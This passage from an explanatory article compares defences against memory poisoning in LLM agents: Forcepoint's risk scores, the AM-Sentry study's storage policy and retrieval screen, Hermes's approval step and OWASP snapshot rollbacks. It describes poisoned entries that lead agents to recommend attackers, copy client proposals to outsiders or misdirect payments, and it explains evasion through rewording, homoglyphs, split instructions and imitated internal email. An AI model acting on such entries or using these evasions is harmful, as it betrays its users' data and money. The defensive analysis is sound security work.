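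A wrong answer can do as much harm as a wrong action if the user relies on it. In Forcepoint's travel example, the agent only recommends the attacker's company, and the user makes the booking. The companies that Microsoft caught also wanted recommendations rather than payments or data. Limits on actions would have done little against these cases, which are the best-documented real examples of memory poisoning.

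A system could refuse to use untrusted entries in answers as well, but Karunanidhi's test shows that answers suffer when those entries contain the evidence. A reasonable compromise may be to apply this rule only to subjects where a mistake is serious, such as medical or financial advice, and to cite the source everywhere else.

### Scoring entries by source and risk

Some systems judge source and content together. Forcepoint's proposal gives each new entry a risk score and holds risky ones until the user confirms them. It treats an unknown web page as a high-risk source, a message from a workplace chat as medium and an internal wiki as low. Phrases such as "from now on" add 30 points to the score, and so does a company, contact or web domain that the organisation hasn't dealt with before.

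An attacker can evade the phrase rule by avoiding the listed expressions, and the rule can also flag legitimate corrections, since users often say "from now on" when they correct their agent. The rule about new contacts is harder to evade, because the attacker usually has to name a company or address. It would need normalised text, since a homoglyph could make a familiar domain look new, or make an attacker's domain look familiar to a human reviewer. Splitting an instruction would probably lower the scores, because each fragment would contain only some of the warning signs.

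TechRadar adds that Forcepoint gives more weight to payment details, VPN settings and security contacts, whatever their source. It also notes that scoring makes poisoning harder but doesn't change how much the agent trusts an entry that gets through.

*When Agents Remember Too Much*, a study from July 2026, tested a more elaborate version of this idea. The researchers simulated an office assistant that reads email and calendar invitations through its tools and remembers what it learns. They wrote 16 attacks and tried them on five memory systems with four language models. One attack was a message introducing an outsider as a colleague who should receive copies of client proposals. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of the attacks and later acted on about 60%.

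When the researchers asked a GPT model to look for prompt injections, it found 85% of the attacks that gave orders but only 6% of those that phrased the same request as a friendly update. They used the friendly versions to test their defence, AM-Sentry.

AM-Sentry has a policy for saving entries, with three levels of strictness, and an optional screen for entries that the agent retrieves. At the lowest level, an LLM judge decides only whether an entry will be useful, which stopped few attacks with most models. At the second level, the judge scores the entry's origin, trustworthiness, type and usefulness from 0 to 1. The software then calculates

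usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The second level stores an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. Vulnerability is the entry's type score multiplied by one minus its origin score. The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction from one has a vulnerability of 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8 and is rejected. Contact information from the same email scores only 0.08. Even from an unknown source, a preference can't score above 0.5, so the vulnerability rule can't reject preferences, contact information or facts. This may help explain why the second level still admitted at least 70% of the attacks with the GPT and Gemini models.

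The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist, which includes whether the entry could redirect messages or leak information. It rejects an entry outright if the judge considers it dangerous. A second judge then looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. This level admitted 15% of the attacks on average with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model.

The screen at retrieval drops entries that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information or contain instructions from an untrusted source. Adding it reduced the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour to under 12% with the three stronger models and about 20% with Llama.

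To measure how much the defence impaired normal use, the researchers gave the agents 32 routine emails and invitations from a simulated working week, some of which changed earlier plans, and then tested what the agents remembered. They report most results for a memory system called A-Mem. Its answers were slightly less close to the reference answers, scoring 0.01 to 0.04 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 for the models that the defence affected most clearly. Its choice of tools was hardly worse. Llama did worse because it also rejected many legitimate entries, and a memory system that stores examples of past tasks became less useful as the policy became stricter.

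These losses are modest, but the test covered only a week of simulated office messages. An average also doesn't show which notes the agent lost, and losing one change of address could matter more than losing several notes about lunch. The strictest setting also needs up to two judge calls for each entry and at least one more for each search.

The study didn't test encoded text or attackers who know about AM-Sentry. It also didn't test several attack messages at once, so its results don't cover instructions split across messages. Most of the protection still comes from a model that reads the entry and estimates where it came from. An attacker might therefore get a better origin score by imitating an internal email, which wouldn't work if the software took the origin from an authenticated channel.

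### Asking the user

Hermes's approval step for new entries is off by default. With it off, according to Nous Research, a background review can add an entry and show only a short notice that the memory has changed. A more detailed notice that previews the new text is also optional.

Hermes is stricter about existing entries. If the background review tries to change or delete one, the change waits for approval even when the general setting is off. The approval applies only to the exact entry the user saw, and Hermes refuses the change if someone has edited the entry in the meantime. This protects good notes from being overwritten, but a new false entry can go straight into memory while the review's later correction of it has to wait for the user.

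User approval is better at catching a command reworded as a preference than a plausible fact, which the user may be unable to judge. It catches encoded text only if the approval screen marks disguised characters. A user who approves fragments one at a time may have no reason to reject any of them, so the user would need to see related entries next to the new one. Hermes's two memory files are short enough to make this practical.

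The user can instead approve the action, as in the last step of Louck's check. This produces fewer questions, because most entries never lead to a payment or a message to an outsider. The questions are also easier to answer, because a user may be unable to judge a note about a supplier's procedures but can check the name, account and amount of a payment. If several fragments have led the agent to a wrong account, the user sees the resulting payment, even when the software can't trace it to the fragments. Approving actions can't correct a false answer, so entries about important facts may still need approval when the agent saves them.

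### Restoring an earlier memory

If an attack succeeds, the operator has to remove its traces. According to OWASP, Agent Memory Guard can save snapshots of the memory and restore one that the operator considers good. It also records each of its decisions, which helps the operator work out when an entry arrived.

A rollback removes encoded, reworded and split content equally well, as long as the snapshot is older than the first harmful entry. Finding such a snapshot can be difficult. In the travel example, the agent used the false entry a month after storing it. By then, an operator who kept only the last 14 daily snapshots would find the entry in all of them.

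Rolling the memory back also removes everything useful that the agent has learned since. If an agent saves ten entries a day and the operator discovers an attack after 30 days, a rollback deletes about 300 entries to remove perhaps one or a few harmful ones. If the store recorded where each entry came from, the operator can restore some of the others, for example by bringing back what the user entered directly and reviewing the rest. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems need provenance and versioning from the moment they store an entry, because controls at retrieval or execution can't provide security alone.

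Deleting only the responsible entry would preserve more of the memory than a rollback. Counterfactual Composition Testing can sometimes identify that entry, but the entry may already have influenced later ones, as it apparently did with the agents' own reports in the tests by Ahad and colleagues. A rollback would have removed those reports too.

Restoring the memory quickly also matters. In the same study, the share of outputs without prohibited identifiers fell to about 19% of its starting level within five sessions and stayed there. Restoring the memory stops further damage of this kind, but it can't retract a report the agent has already sent or reverse a payment it has made.
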